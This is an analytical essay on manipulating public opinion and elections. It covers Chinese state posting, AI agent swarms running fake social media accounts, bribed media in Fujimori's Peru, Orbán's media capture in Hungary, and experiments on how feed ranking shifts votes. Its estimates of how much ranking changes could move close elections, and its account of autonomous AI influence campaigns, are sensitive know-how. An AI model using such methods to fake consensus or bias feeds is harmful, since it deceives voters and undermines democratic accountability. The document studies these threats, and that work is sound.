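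To see whether Zhanggong was typical, the researchers looked in 100 randomly chosen counties for accounts that had responded to the county government's posts and had ten or fewer followers. Cheerleading made up 64 per cent of what these accounts posted, and argument about 4 per cent. The researchers then posed as ordinary users and asked account holders whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Among those who replied, 59 per cent of the suspected government posters said yes, compared with 57 per cent of the posters known from the leak and 19 per cent of people who were probably not involved. Few people replied, but the similar results for suspected and known posters suggest that the method picked out the right accounts.

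King and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million posts a year. The figure is rougher than it looks, because in scaling up from Jiangxi province to the whole country, they multiply by one count of Jiangxi's internet users and then divide by a smaller one. Using the same count both times gives about 330 million. They also calculate that 212 million of the posts go onto commercial sites, among some 80 billion others. That is about 1 post in 380, but they report 1 in 178, which matches the full 448 million.

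They could not measure how well the distraction works. The posts make it harder for angry people to discover how many others are angry, which may be all that a sitting government needs, but they do little to fake a majority on any disputed question, even if the distraction works well. The work took the staff of hundreds of offices who already obeyed the government, rather than a small group, so the programme is more an example of a state using its officials online than of anyone managing without them.

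### Accounts run by AI agents

AI could remove the need for those staff. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate while varying their tone, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. A swarm could seed the same opinion in many separate communities and produce what they call a "synthetic consensus", an illusion that most people agree. They say this may happen, depending on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

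In 2026, operators working for Iran, China and Israeli companies adapted freely available Chinese AI models to run hundreds of agents, according to The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. The agents opened fake accounts and posted from them on their own. Accounts in the Iranian campaign posed as ordinary Americans and attracted nearly 80,000 followers. One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, bought about 10,000 accounts and had agents run about 1,000 of them, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *"Bot Armies" of Iran and China* (2026). The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, on topics that the AI model chose. IntelEye's co-founder called this a defensive experiment, and Meta removed most of the accounts.

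These campaigns were still small. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) distinguishes true swarms from sets of fake personas that humans direct, and finds no proof that fully autonomous, self-reinforcing networks are in wide use. In August, Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts when it acted against an Iranian operation of this type, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

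Larger operations have not always reached larger audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, whose tactics included flooding critical discussions with irrelevant posts. The programme's campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister, got almost no response. None of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and platforms removed nearly 200 of its accounts in the first few days. OpenAI also found that some AI-written posts from a Russian network had tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch had almost none. The main difference seemed to be how popular the posting account already was.

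Operators can also try to fake an audience. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, a pro-Russian network used bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated videos about Democratic candidates. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* describes a clip with 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts. Someone who saw only the view count might have thought the clip was popular, but the lack of likes showed that the views were inflated.

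View and follower counts don't measure what readers came to believe about other people's opinions. The best evidence on effects that Schroeder and colleagues cite is from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which people ran by hand. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. This is evidence that the operation didn't persuade people, but someone can keep their own opinion while changing their estimate of everyone else's. The case for synthetic consensus therefore relies on people's general tendency to follow their peers, and has little support so far from measurements of real campaigns.

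### Detection and distrust

Meta (2026) took action against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last three months of 2025, yet estimated that fakes made up about 5 per cent of daily users. Detection often depends on finding accounts that behave too much alike, which AI agents can avoid by varying their wording and timing. Researchers are therefore looking for patterns across many messages. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) planted AI-written campaigns in real data and recovered the clear ones. Evasion is improving too. In Uganda, fake activity was easy to identify during the 2021 election but much less visible in 2026, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Elections and power in the digital age* (2026).

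The known campaigns are those that someone caught, so they probably include too many clumsy ones. Most also had to evade platforms that wanted to remove them. A platform's owner, or a government that the platform obeys, could leave its own fake accounts alone and change the displayed counts directly. The failures of foreign operations are therefore weak evidence about what an insider could do. But insiders also have more to lose from exposure, and even suspicion of manipulation can have serious consequences, as when Romania's constitutional court annulled the 2024 presidential election.

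Readers' distrust is a harder problem for the faker. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that most people support a movement, and then sees thousands of posts in its favour. If a popular movement would produce such a wave 80 per cent of the time and an unpopular one 10 per cent of the time, the reader should raise that estimate to about 67 per cent. If cheap AI accounts let unpopular movements produce one 70 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 22 per cent. The posts are then almost worthless as evidence of popularity, even for a movement with real supporters.

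People are also bad at telling which posts are fake. King and colleagues examined posts by Chinese users whom others had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party, and 65 per cent argued with critics or taunted foreigners, which the real government posters hardly ever did. Schroeder and colleagues expect such false accusations to be used against genuine users, and suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion.

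Confusion about public support helps rulers more than challengers. A ruler is safe as long as people who dislike the government can't tell how many others would join them. A challenger has to convince people that enough others will act, and needs evidence that an unpopular group couldn't have produced.

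## Taking and keeping office through captured media

People who doubt what strangers post online may still trust the evening news, so a group that wants votes can try to control news outlets. This is called media capture, and governments or factions do it through ownership, bribes, advertising or regulation. The best record of it comes from Peru in the 1990s, because the man who captured the country's media filmed himself doing it.

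### What Montesinos paid

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 as a political novice with no real party. In 1992 he carried out a self-coup, closing Congress and suspending the constitution, and in 1995 he won re-election. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, spent 1998 to 2000 securing him a third term. Montesinos made many of the people he bribed sign contracts and receipts, and he videotaped the handovers so that he could ruin anyone who turned on him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid across the institutions that might have stopped him.

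| Whom Montesinos paid | Usual monthly payment to one of them (US dollars) | Monthly total (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition legislators | 5,000 to 20,000 | Under 300,000 |
| Senior judges | 5,000 to 10,000 | About 250,000 for all judges |
| Owners of the three biggest private television channels | 500,000 to 1.5 million | More than 3 million for all channels |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because no payment records survive for 26 of them. But one channel's bribe was about five times what all the opposition politicians received combined.

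Montesinos paid Channel 2's owners 500,000 dollars a month to let him review each day's news before it aired and to broadcast nothing about candidates or political issues without his written approval. One tabloid charged by the item, and a front-page headline cost 3,000 to 4,000 dollars. Montesinos boasted that he met the television owners every day at 12.30 to plan the evening news.

McMillan and Zoido explain the difference in price mainly by bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in theirs and inform for him. Since he needed only some of the 69 opposition members, he could pass over anyone who asked for too much. On the Supreme Court he needed three of the five judges. But a single popular channel that held out could expose him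 to the whole country, so he needed all of them, and each owner could charge more.

They also think television cost more because more was at stake, since a broadcast that exposed the government could solve the coordination problem that kept citizens from acting. They conclude that television was the strongest check on the government.

The prices are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. They show that Montesinos valued control of television at more than 3 million dollars a month, but a price also depends on how rich the sellers are and how many there are. A Supreme Court majority might have been worth just as much to him and still have cost less, because he had plenty of judges to choose from.

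McMillan and Zoido also argue that controlling the judges would have been useless to Montesinos without the media, while controlling the media had some value even without the judges. Yet he needed a judge to complete his control of television. In 1997 Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, began broadcasting investigations of the intelligence service after turning down, by his own account, a $19 million bribe. The interior ministry stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship, and the law barred foreigners from owning a channel. A compliant judge then handed the channel to minority shareholders who supported the government.

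The money also came largely from the state. It included the intelligence service's secret budget, unrecorded cash from the interior ministry and the armed forces, and a cut of government contracts. Montesinos could buy the media on this scale because his side already held the presidency.

### The channel he left out

Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable news channel with a few tens of thousands of viewers. He may have thought it too small to matter. It also belonged to the newspaper *El Comercio*, a profitable family business that may not have been for sale at any price.

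On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played reporters a videotape from Montesinos's own collection. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, 15,000 dollars a month to join the president's party. Channel N ran the tape repeatedly. Montesinos ordered the owners of the other channels to play the story down and warned that they would fall with him, but they soon began to show the tape too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, less than six months after an election that many Peruvians thought he had rigged.

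Channel N's audience was too small to bring down a president. McMillan and Zoido suggest that the owners of the big channels reported on the tape because so many people had already seen it or heard about it. An owner who kept silent after that would have lost viewers without protecting anybody. This makes media capture fragile in a way that market share doesn't measure, because a leak through one outlet can change the incentives of all the others.

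The government was already weak when this happened. Its majority in Congress was only a few months old and depended on bribes, and economic growth had averaged 1.2 per cent a year since 1998. The same tape might have done Fujimori much less harm in 1995, when he was popular for ending hyperinflation and defeating the Shining Path guerrillas.

### How many votes broadcasting moves

Peru's records can't show how many votes Montesinos's money won, because nearly every voter had the same captured channels. Measuring the effect requires comparing otherwise similar voters who could watch or hear different things. Economists have made such comparisons where terrain and transmitter locations gave some towns a signal but not others.

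Lisa Klaassen starts from the Nazis and radio in arguing that new communications technologies change who can seize power. But *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2015), which compared areas with better and worse reception, found that radio worked against the Nazis until they were in government. While Weimar governments controlled the radio and used it for political news that favoured them, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. The Nazis still became the largest party in July 1932, through rallies, marches and a dense network of local branches.

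Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, which gave him control of the radio. Five weeks of Nazi broadcasts before the election of 5 March reversed radio's earlier effect. The party's share rose from 33.1 per cent in November 1932 to 43.9 per cent, but radio accounts for only part of the rise, since stormtroopers were also attacking opponents and the police were arresting thousands of Communists. The Nazis still had no majority of their own. Later that month, Hitler got the power to make laws without parliament by keeping the Communist deputies out and winning over the Catholic Centre Party while stormtroopers crowded the building.

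Adena and colleagues also found that the effect of Nazi radio depended on listeners' existing views. It increased denunciations of Jews and anti-Semitic acts in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and reduced them in places with little such history.

The largest estimate comes from Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, when NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it, and the reach of its signal was largely unrelated to politics after accounting for other differences between places. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, estimated that access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party, Unity, by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. People who watched NTV were also more likely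 to vote for the opposition than others who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier.

Unity won about 23 per cent of the vote. If the estimate held everywhere, it would have won about 30 per cent without NTV, enough to beat the Communists to first place but far short of a majority. Unity was only a few months old, so voters knew little about it except what television showed them. An established party would probably gain or lose less from television coverage. The government took control of NTV in 2001 through the state-controlled gas company Gazprom.

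Silvio Berlusconi's rise in Italy is closer to the case of a private owner with no office, because he built a television business before he had a party. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared towns that received his network, Mediaset, before 1985, when it showed only light entertainment, with towns that received it later. The towns with early access gave more votes to Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, when he first ran in 1994. The difference was small, roughly one or two percentage points, but it lasted for five elections.

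Berlusconi had no party to promote in those early years, and viewers were not watching propaganda for him. Most of the effect came from very young and elderly people, who watched the most. Durante and colleagues also found that people who had watched Mediaset's entertainment as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and suggest that this left them more open to Berlusconi's populist campaigns. If they are right, control of a medium can have political effects long after the broadcasts, even without political content, but these effects are too slow to plan a takeover around.

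The Italian estimate leaves out most of what Berlusconi gained from television. It compares towns by how early they got Mediaset, but nearly everyone could watch it by 1994, so the comparison can't show what he gained from owning three national channels during the campaign itself. All three studies measure the effect of a somewhat different mix of outlets, not the effect of controlling nearly all outlets for a decade.

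### Ruling by reputation

In *Informational Autocrats* (2018), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many recent autocrats stay in power by persuading the public that they are competent, where older dictators relied on terror and ideology. Their evidence includes a decline in state violence, greater efforts to hide the violence that remains, and speeches about performance rather than threats. They also find that elites and the wider public see such governments differently. In Gallup's polls, highly educated people are more critical of the government than others in authoritarian states and less critical in democracies.

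*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models this formally. A leader is either competent or incompetent, and citizens can't see which. They judge from their living standards, from state propaganda, and from what an informed elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that the leader is incompetent, they overthrow him. The leader can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying the elite's silence or police, but he has to fund this with taxes that lower citizens' living standards.

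Here is an invented example of how this could work even on citizens who know that the leader censors the news. Suppose they start out thinking a leader is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and remove any leader they think has less than a 25 per cent chance of being competent. A bad year for the economy is 2.5 times as likely under an incompetent leader, so after one bad year they put the chance that the leader is competent at 29 per cent.

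The citizens then look at the press. Suppose a free press would criticise an incompetent leader 90 per cent of the time and a competent one 10 per cent of the time. If criticism appeared, the citizens would put the chance that their leader is competent at 4 per cent, and the leader would lose power. Now suppose an incompetent leader can use bribes and censorship to reduce the 90 per cent to 40 per cent. Citizens who see no criticism know that this is weak evidence of competence, but it still raises their estimate to about 38 per cent, and the leader survives.

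A severe crisis changes the result. If such a crisis were five times as likely under an incompetent leader as under a competent one, citizens who experienced it would put the chance that their leader was competent at 23 per cent, even if the press stayed silent, and would remove him. An earlier version of the theory, in Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive*, similarly shows that incompetent dictators can survive if economic shocks are not too large. In that model, censorship and buying off the elite can replace one another, while propaganda works better alongside either. In hard times, a ruler who relies on censorship spends relatively more on both censorship and propaganda.

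Part of the measured decline in violence may be a decline in reporting. If newer autocrats hide their brutality better, counts of killings and political prisoners will miss more of it.

Low levels of violence can also mean that earlier violence has already intimidated people. Editors who have seen a colleague lose his business and his citizenship, as Ivcher did, need little further pressure to comply. Montesinos told an associate that ordering deaths would be madness, yet he also ran death squads and blackmailed people with tapes from a brothel where his agents had hidden cameras. When a regime relies on both reputation and fear, their effects are hard to separate, and a survey that finds a president popular can't reveal how many people answered out of caution.

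Rulers can also switch from one method to the other. For much of the 2000s Vladimir Putin relied on rising incomes and friendly television, and tolerated some critical outlets with small audiences. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, his government shut or drove out most of the remaining critical outlets and made "false information" about the army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. A leader needs police and judges who will carry out such a switch. If autocrats manage their reputations while conditions are good, then control of the news lets them avoid using force, but they still need to have it available.

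The theory may also credit the media with popularity that had other causes. Peru's inflation fell from 7,540 per cent in 1990 to 10.5 per cent in 1995, and the police captured the leader of the Shining Path in 1992. Both would have won Fujimori support even with a free press. He needed Montesinos's purchases most in his last years, after growth had slowed, and by then they kept him in office only briefly.

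### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Hungary shows that an elected government can capture much of the media and still lose. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in April 2010, before it controlled most of the media. Parliament then created a new Media Council, and Fidesz's nominees took every seat. The government brought the public broadcasters under one management and dismissed hundreds of their staff. Ministries and state companies moved their advertising to friendly outlets, which left critical ones short of money and cheaper to buy.

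Businessmen close to Orbán bought TV2, one of the two big commercial channels, and the popular news site Origo passed to pro-government owners. In 2016 the owner of *Népszabadság*, the leading opposition daily, closed it overnight and soon sold its publishing company to a firm connected with Lőrinc Mészáros, an old friend of Orbán's. In November 2018 pro-government owners gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. Unlike Montesinos, Fidesz did almost all of this openly and legally.

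Orbán came to control 80 per cent of Hungarian media, according to *Câștigătorii și învinșii alegerilor din Ungaria*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. In the 2022 campaign the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on state television, and Fidesz won with 54.1 per cent. The opposition still had RTL, one of the two big commercial channels, several independent news sites, and the foreign-owned platforms YouTube and Facebook.

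Orbán's most dangerous opponent reached the public through this gap. Péter Magyar had been a Fidesz insider, once married to the justice minister. In February 2024, just after the independent site 444 revealed that Hungary's president had pardoned a man who helped cover up child abuse, Magyar attacked the government in a long interview on the YouTube channel Partizán. The interview drew more than a million views in a country of fewer than ten million people. Like Channel N, Partizán was outside the captured system, but it could reach far more people from the start.

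Magyar took over a small party, Tisza, which won the parliamentary election on 12 April 2026. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review by the democracy-advocacy network D-Hub, reports final figures of 55.3 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats for Tisza, and 36.7 per cent and 52 seats for Fidesz. The far-right party Our Homeland won the other six. Turnout was 79 per cent, about nine points higher than in 2022. Orbán conceded on election night, before officials had finished counting.

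Explanations of Orbán's defeat differ in emphasis. Geo News' *Magyar ends Trump-backed Orban's 16-year rule in major Hungary election upset* (2026) attributes it to voters weary of economic stagnation, international isolation and oligarchs amassing wealth. Jurnalul calls independent journalists decisive because they exposed the government's Kremlin links and documented how the secret services acted against the opposition. D-Hub gives most of the credit to organising, noting that Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages and that over 2,500 local groups called "Tisza Islands" carried the campaign into places where captured outlets dominated the news. It also judges that Orbán's AI-made campaign material failed to persuade, and that Magyar turned some of it into jokes.

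Unsurprisingly, a newspaper credits journalists and a network of campaigners credits campaigning. None of the three sources tried to measure the causes, and their explanations are compatible. Economic stagnation gave people a reason to distrust the official news, because they could check it against their own wages. They learned whom to blame from independent reporting, and local groups gave them a way to act and showed them that their neighbours agreed. Guriev and Treisman's model predicts roughly this after a long run of bad years, except that Hungarians could remove their leader by voting.

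The captured media may still have helped Fidesz, which won more than a third of the vote despite sixteen years in power and a weak economy. But Tisza led by 18.6 points, so the government would have needed to move about nine voters in every hundred from Tisza to Fidesz to draw level, on top of any it was already holding through its media.

Much of what Fidesz had captured depended on its holding office. The day after the election, Magyar said he would suspend the state broadcasters' news until their coverage was unbiased (Reuters, *Hungary's election winner Magyar says to suspend state media news broadcast*, 2026). In July his government ordered the broadcasters to stop all news programmes for the time being (Lercher, *«Schluss mit Propaganda»*, 2026). The order ended Orbán's use of those stations and showed that a new prime minister could silence them just as easily.

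### What captured media are worth to a party without voters

A simple calculation helps separate an advantage from a substitute. Let *v* be the share of voters who would support a party under a free press, and *k* the share of everyone else whom captured media could win over. The party's support is then

$$v + k(1 - v)$$

The Russian study gives a generous value for *k*, about 0.11. On its estimate, Unity would have won about 21 per cent of the vote where everyone could receive NTV and about 30 per cent where nobody could. Removing the channel would therefore have won over about 9 of every 79 people who would not otherwise have voted for Unity.

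| Support under a free press | Support with captured media, if *k* is 0.11 | Value of *k* needed to reach half the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 51% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 38% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.44 |

For a party with nearly half the voters, capture on this scale could decide the election. A party with a tenth of the voters would need an effect four times as large as the one in Russia. The formula also assumes that all non-supporters are equally easy to persuade, so it overstates what small parties can gain. The German evidence suggests that propaganda works best on people who already lean towards it, and a small party has fewer such people. Years of near-total control might produce a higher *k* than one missing channel did, but Fidesz had such control and still fell far short of half the vote.

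A few percentage points of the vote can matter a great deal when electoral rules magnify them. In Hungary in 2014, under rules that Fidesz had rewritten, the party won about 45 per cent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution. A party in that position can use its majority to capture more of the media, which then helps it stay in office. Once Fidesz had lost its lead, the same rules gave Tisza 71 per cent of the seats for 55 per cent of the vote. So the government most likely to keep power through captured media is one that has lost some support but still has 40 or 45 per cent of the vote, particularly if the opposition is divided.

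A group that does not already hold office has fewer ways to capture media. Montesinos bought owners with public money, Fidesz captured outlets with public advertising and a parliamentary majority, and the Nazis got the radio from the state. Berlusconi is the exception, since he owned Italy's three biggest private television channels before he entered politics. He still had to found a party, which he staffed largely from his company's advertising arm, and win votes. Forza Italia came first in March 1994 with 21 per cent of the vote, and he could govern only in alliance with other parties that had their own voters. One of them, the Northern League, withdrew its support that December, and he resigned after seven months as prime minister.

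## Changing votes by ranking what people see

Berlusconi's channels showed every viewer the same programmes, so his rivals could watch them and complain. The owner of a social media platform can show each voter something different, and can change what they see without buying an outlet or firing an editor.

### Where an owner can intervene

Most large platforms build their feeds in roughly the same way. When someone opens the app, software gathers a pool of recent posts, some from accounts that person follows and some from strangers. A model predicts how likely the person is to like, reply to or share each post. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results and puts the highest scores first. With only two kinds of reaction, a post's score is

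$$d \times (w_{like}\,p_{like} + w_{reply}\,p_{reply})$$

where each *p* is a predicted probability, each *w* is a weight, and *d* is a multiplier that equals 1 unless the company wants to promote or demote the post.

Suppose a news outlet's post has a 10 per cent chance of getting a like and a 1 per cent chance of getting a reply, while an angry activist's post has chances of 5 and 3 per cent. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10, the activist's post scores 0.35 and the outlet's 0.20. If both reactions count for 1, the outlet's post scores 0.11 and the activist's 0.08. The choice of weights therefore decides which post a user sees first, even though neither set refers to politics.

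An owner can also demote a whole category of posts by lowering *d*. Meta did this to news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compared 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organisations with posts by 21 other pages, such as sports leagues and shops. Reactions to news fell by about 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, although the news organisations did not post less. Reactions to the other pages rose. After Meta dropped the policy in January 2025, reactions to news began to recover.

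The same multiplier can raise or lower the reach of one account. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers at Twitter, now X, had multiplied the scores of posts by Elon Musk, who had bought the company a few months earlier, by 1,000. They did this after one of his posts about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. Owners can also change the order of search results and which accounts a platform recommends that people follow. Those recommendations affect every later feed.

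A post's position affects how much attention it gets more than how people judge it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people identical Reddit posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top of the page to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40 per cent, though few participants thought position had influenced them. The move made no detectable difference to how trustworthy or well made they found the post. Ranking therefore mainly controls which arguments people see, and the platform's owner still depends on those arguments to persuade them.

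### Search order in the laboratory

The largest measured effects come from search engines. The psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments in 2015, which Epstein (2023) attached to his testimony to the US Senate. Participants read short biographies of the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on an imitation of Google, and chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate first, others saw pages favouring a rival first, and a control group saw an order that favoured no candidate.

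In one experiment, 2,100 Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Of these, 1,400 saw search results biased towards one candidate, which raised the number choosing that candidate by 37 per cent, from 701 before searching to 961 afterwards. That is a net change of about 19 people in every 100. The researchers had moved one page favouring the other candidate into third place to hide the bias, and 91 per cent of participants showed no sign of noticing the bias.

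These participants knew almost nothing about the candidates, had no other source of information and had nothing at stake in the vote. The effect was about half as large among the minority who said they knew the candidates well, at 19 per cent against 39 per cent. The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 election, with 2,150 undecided voters who were familiar with the candidates. The number choosing the favoured candidate rose by only about a tenth. Search order may therefore affect votes most when the candidates are obscure, and least in a contest for control of a state.

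### Facebook's experiments on its own users

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

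Public voting records for 6.3 million users showed that the message with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the message without faces had no effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the experiment produced 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 more through the close friends of people who saw the message.

Facebook sent the message to supporters of every party, but the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has pointed out that a company could send it only to those who favour one candidate. If Facebook had shown the message only to one party's supporters, and they made up half its users, that party might have gained 170,000 votes. About 89 million people voted in 2010, so this would be 0.2 points of the national margin. The gain would be smaller if the indirect effect, which is harder to measure, was overestimated.

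*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises a larger set of experiments that Meta worked on with outside academics before the 2020 presidential election. In one, the researchers gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). In other experiments, the researchers removed reshared posts or cut what users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. All these experiments changed what people saw, but the researchers detected no effect on political polarisation.

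In a further experiment, researchers paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election and found no significant effect on turnout or on opinions of Donald Trump. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on turnout or on how people rated the candidates.

These results rule out large effects but not small ones. The economist Cunningham (2023) notes that the feed experiments could miss changes in hostility between parties smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a change of 1.5 percentage points in vote choice, so they could easily have missed a change half that size. The experiment in which people left the platforms could rule out only turnout effects above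 about 1.6 points, four times the effect of the 2010 message.

Cunningham also argues that the effect on a whole society could be 10 or 20 times larger than the effect on individuals in these experiments, because participants' friends kept their usual feeds and the surveys came after only about six weeks. He still doubts that social media caused most of America's polarisation, which had been growing for 20 years before social media existed.

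More importantly for someone planning to seize power, these experiments did not test a feed designed to help a candidate. Neil Malhotra, a political scientist who worked on the research, suggests that boosting certain content could have a stronger effect than reducing it (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*). Meta also helped to choose the research questions. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda". Under Meta's emergency measures, views of large cascades of misinformation fell almost to zero in the last two weeks before the election, which shows how fast a company can act.

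### The X experiment

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found an effect by testing what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed as well as when they stop. They worked without X's cooperation, using a setting that let users choose between chronological and algorithmic feeds. In the summer of 2023, the polling company YouGov recruited active American users, about three-quarters of whom already used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85 per cent said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

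The table compares people who changed feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Effect of switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
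| Holding a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political attitudes (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21). But it did not detectably change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

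Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had fewer posts by news organisations (11.3 per cent, against 26.7 per cent in the chronological feed) and more by political activists (27.3 per cent, against 21.5 per cent).

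Gauthier and colleagues think that switching the algorithm off had no effect because people had already changed whom they followed. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After seven weeks, people whom the researchers had moved to the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. This could also explain why Meta's experiments found so little effect, since most participants had used an algorithmic feed for years before researchers took it away.

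*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) also supports this mechanism. In its field experiment, researchers gave young Americans incentives to follow progressive-minded video creators during the 2024 campaign, and their policy attitudes moved to the left. A few weeks of biased recommendations could therefore keep influencing users after the owner had returned the platform to neutral ranking.

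The X study included 4,965 people, but its estimate of the effect of switching the algorithm on comes from only the 1,206 who began on the chronological feed, so the result is less secure. People who choose that feed may differ from other users, for instance in wanting more control over what they see. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for personality. The effect also came mainly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats hardly changed.

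### The audit with synthetic users

Surveys of real people are slow and expensive, so researchers also audit platforms with accounts they control. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the presidential election, to 28 November. An AI agent operated each account, playing one of 14 characters based on census data and surveys of political opinion. It read each post and decided whether to like it, follow the author, look at the replies or move on.

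The agents saw more than 200,000 posts. X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content than the chronological feed. The algorithm promoted right-leaning posts to both left- and right-leaning users, and showed right-leaning users fewer left-leaning posts than the chronological feed did.

The audit found bias on X in the same direction as the earlier experiment, and it avoided the problem of people choosing their own feeds. But it measured only what accounts saw, and nearly all of its data came from after Americans had voted, so it can't establish what X showed voters during the campaign or whether any of them changed their minds.

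### From reach to result

Let *r* be the share of voters that a platform reaches and *s* the net share of those people who switch from one candidate to the other. Each person who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by

$$2 \times r \times s$$

If a platform reaches 20 per cent of voters and 2 in 100 of them switch sides, 0.4 per cent of all voters have switched and the margin changes by 0.8 points. If it reaches half of voters and the same proportion switch, the margin changes by 2 points. If it reaches 20 per cent but only 1 in 200 switch, the margin changes by 0.2 points.

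Turned round, the formula gives the rate of switching that an owner would have needed to reverse a real result.

| Election | Winning margin (points) | Switchers needed per 100 people reached, if the platform reaches 20% of voters | The same, if it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, US presidential election, 2000 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| South Korea, presidential election, 2022 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
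| Pennsylvania, US presidential election, 2024 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Brazil, presidential election, 2022 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Hungary, parliamentary election, 2026 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 18.6 |

A platform that reaches half the voters could decide a very close election with an effect too small for Meta's experiments to detect. But an owner can't know a year ahead which elections will be that close, and even a very successful campaign would not have prevented Orbán's defeat. The Russian television channel NTV had a much larger estimated effect, but the party it affected was only months old.

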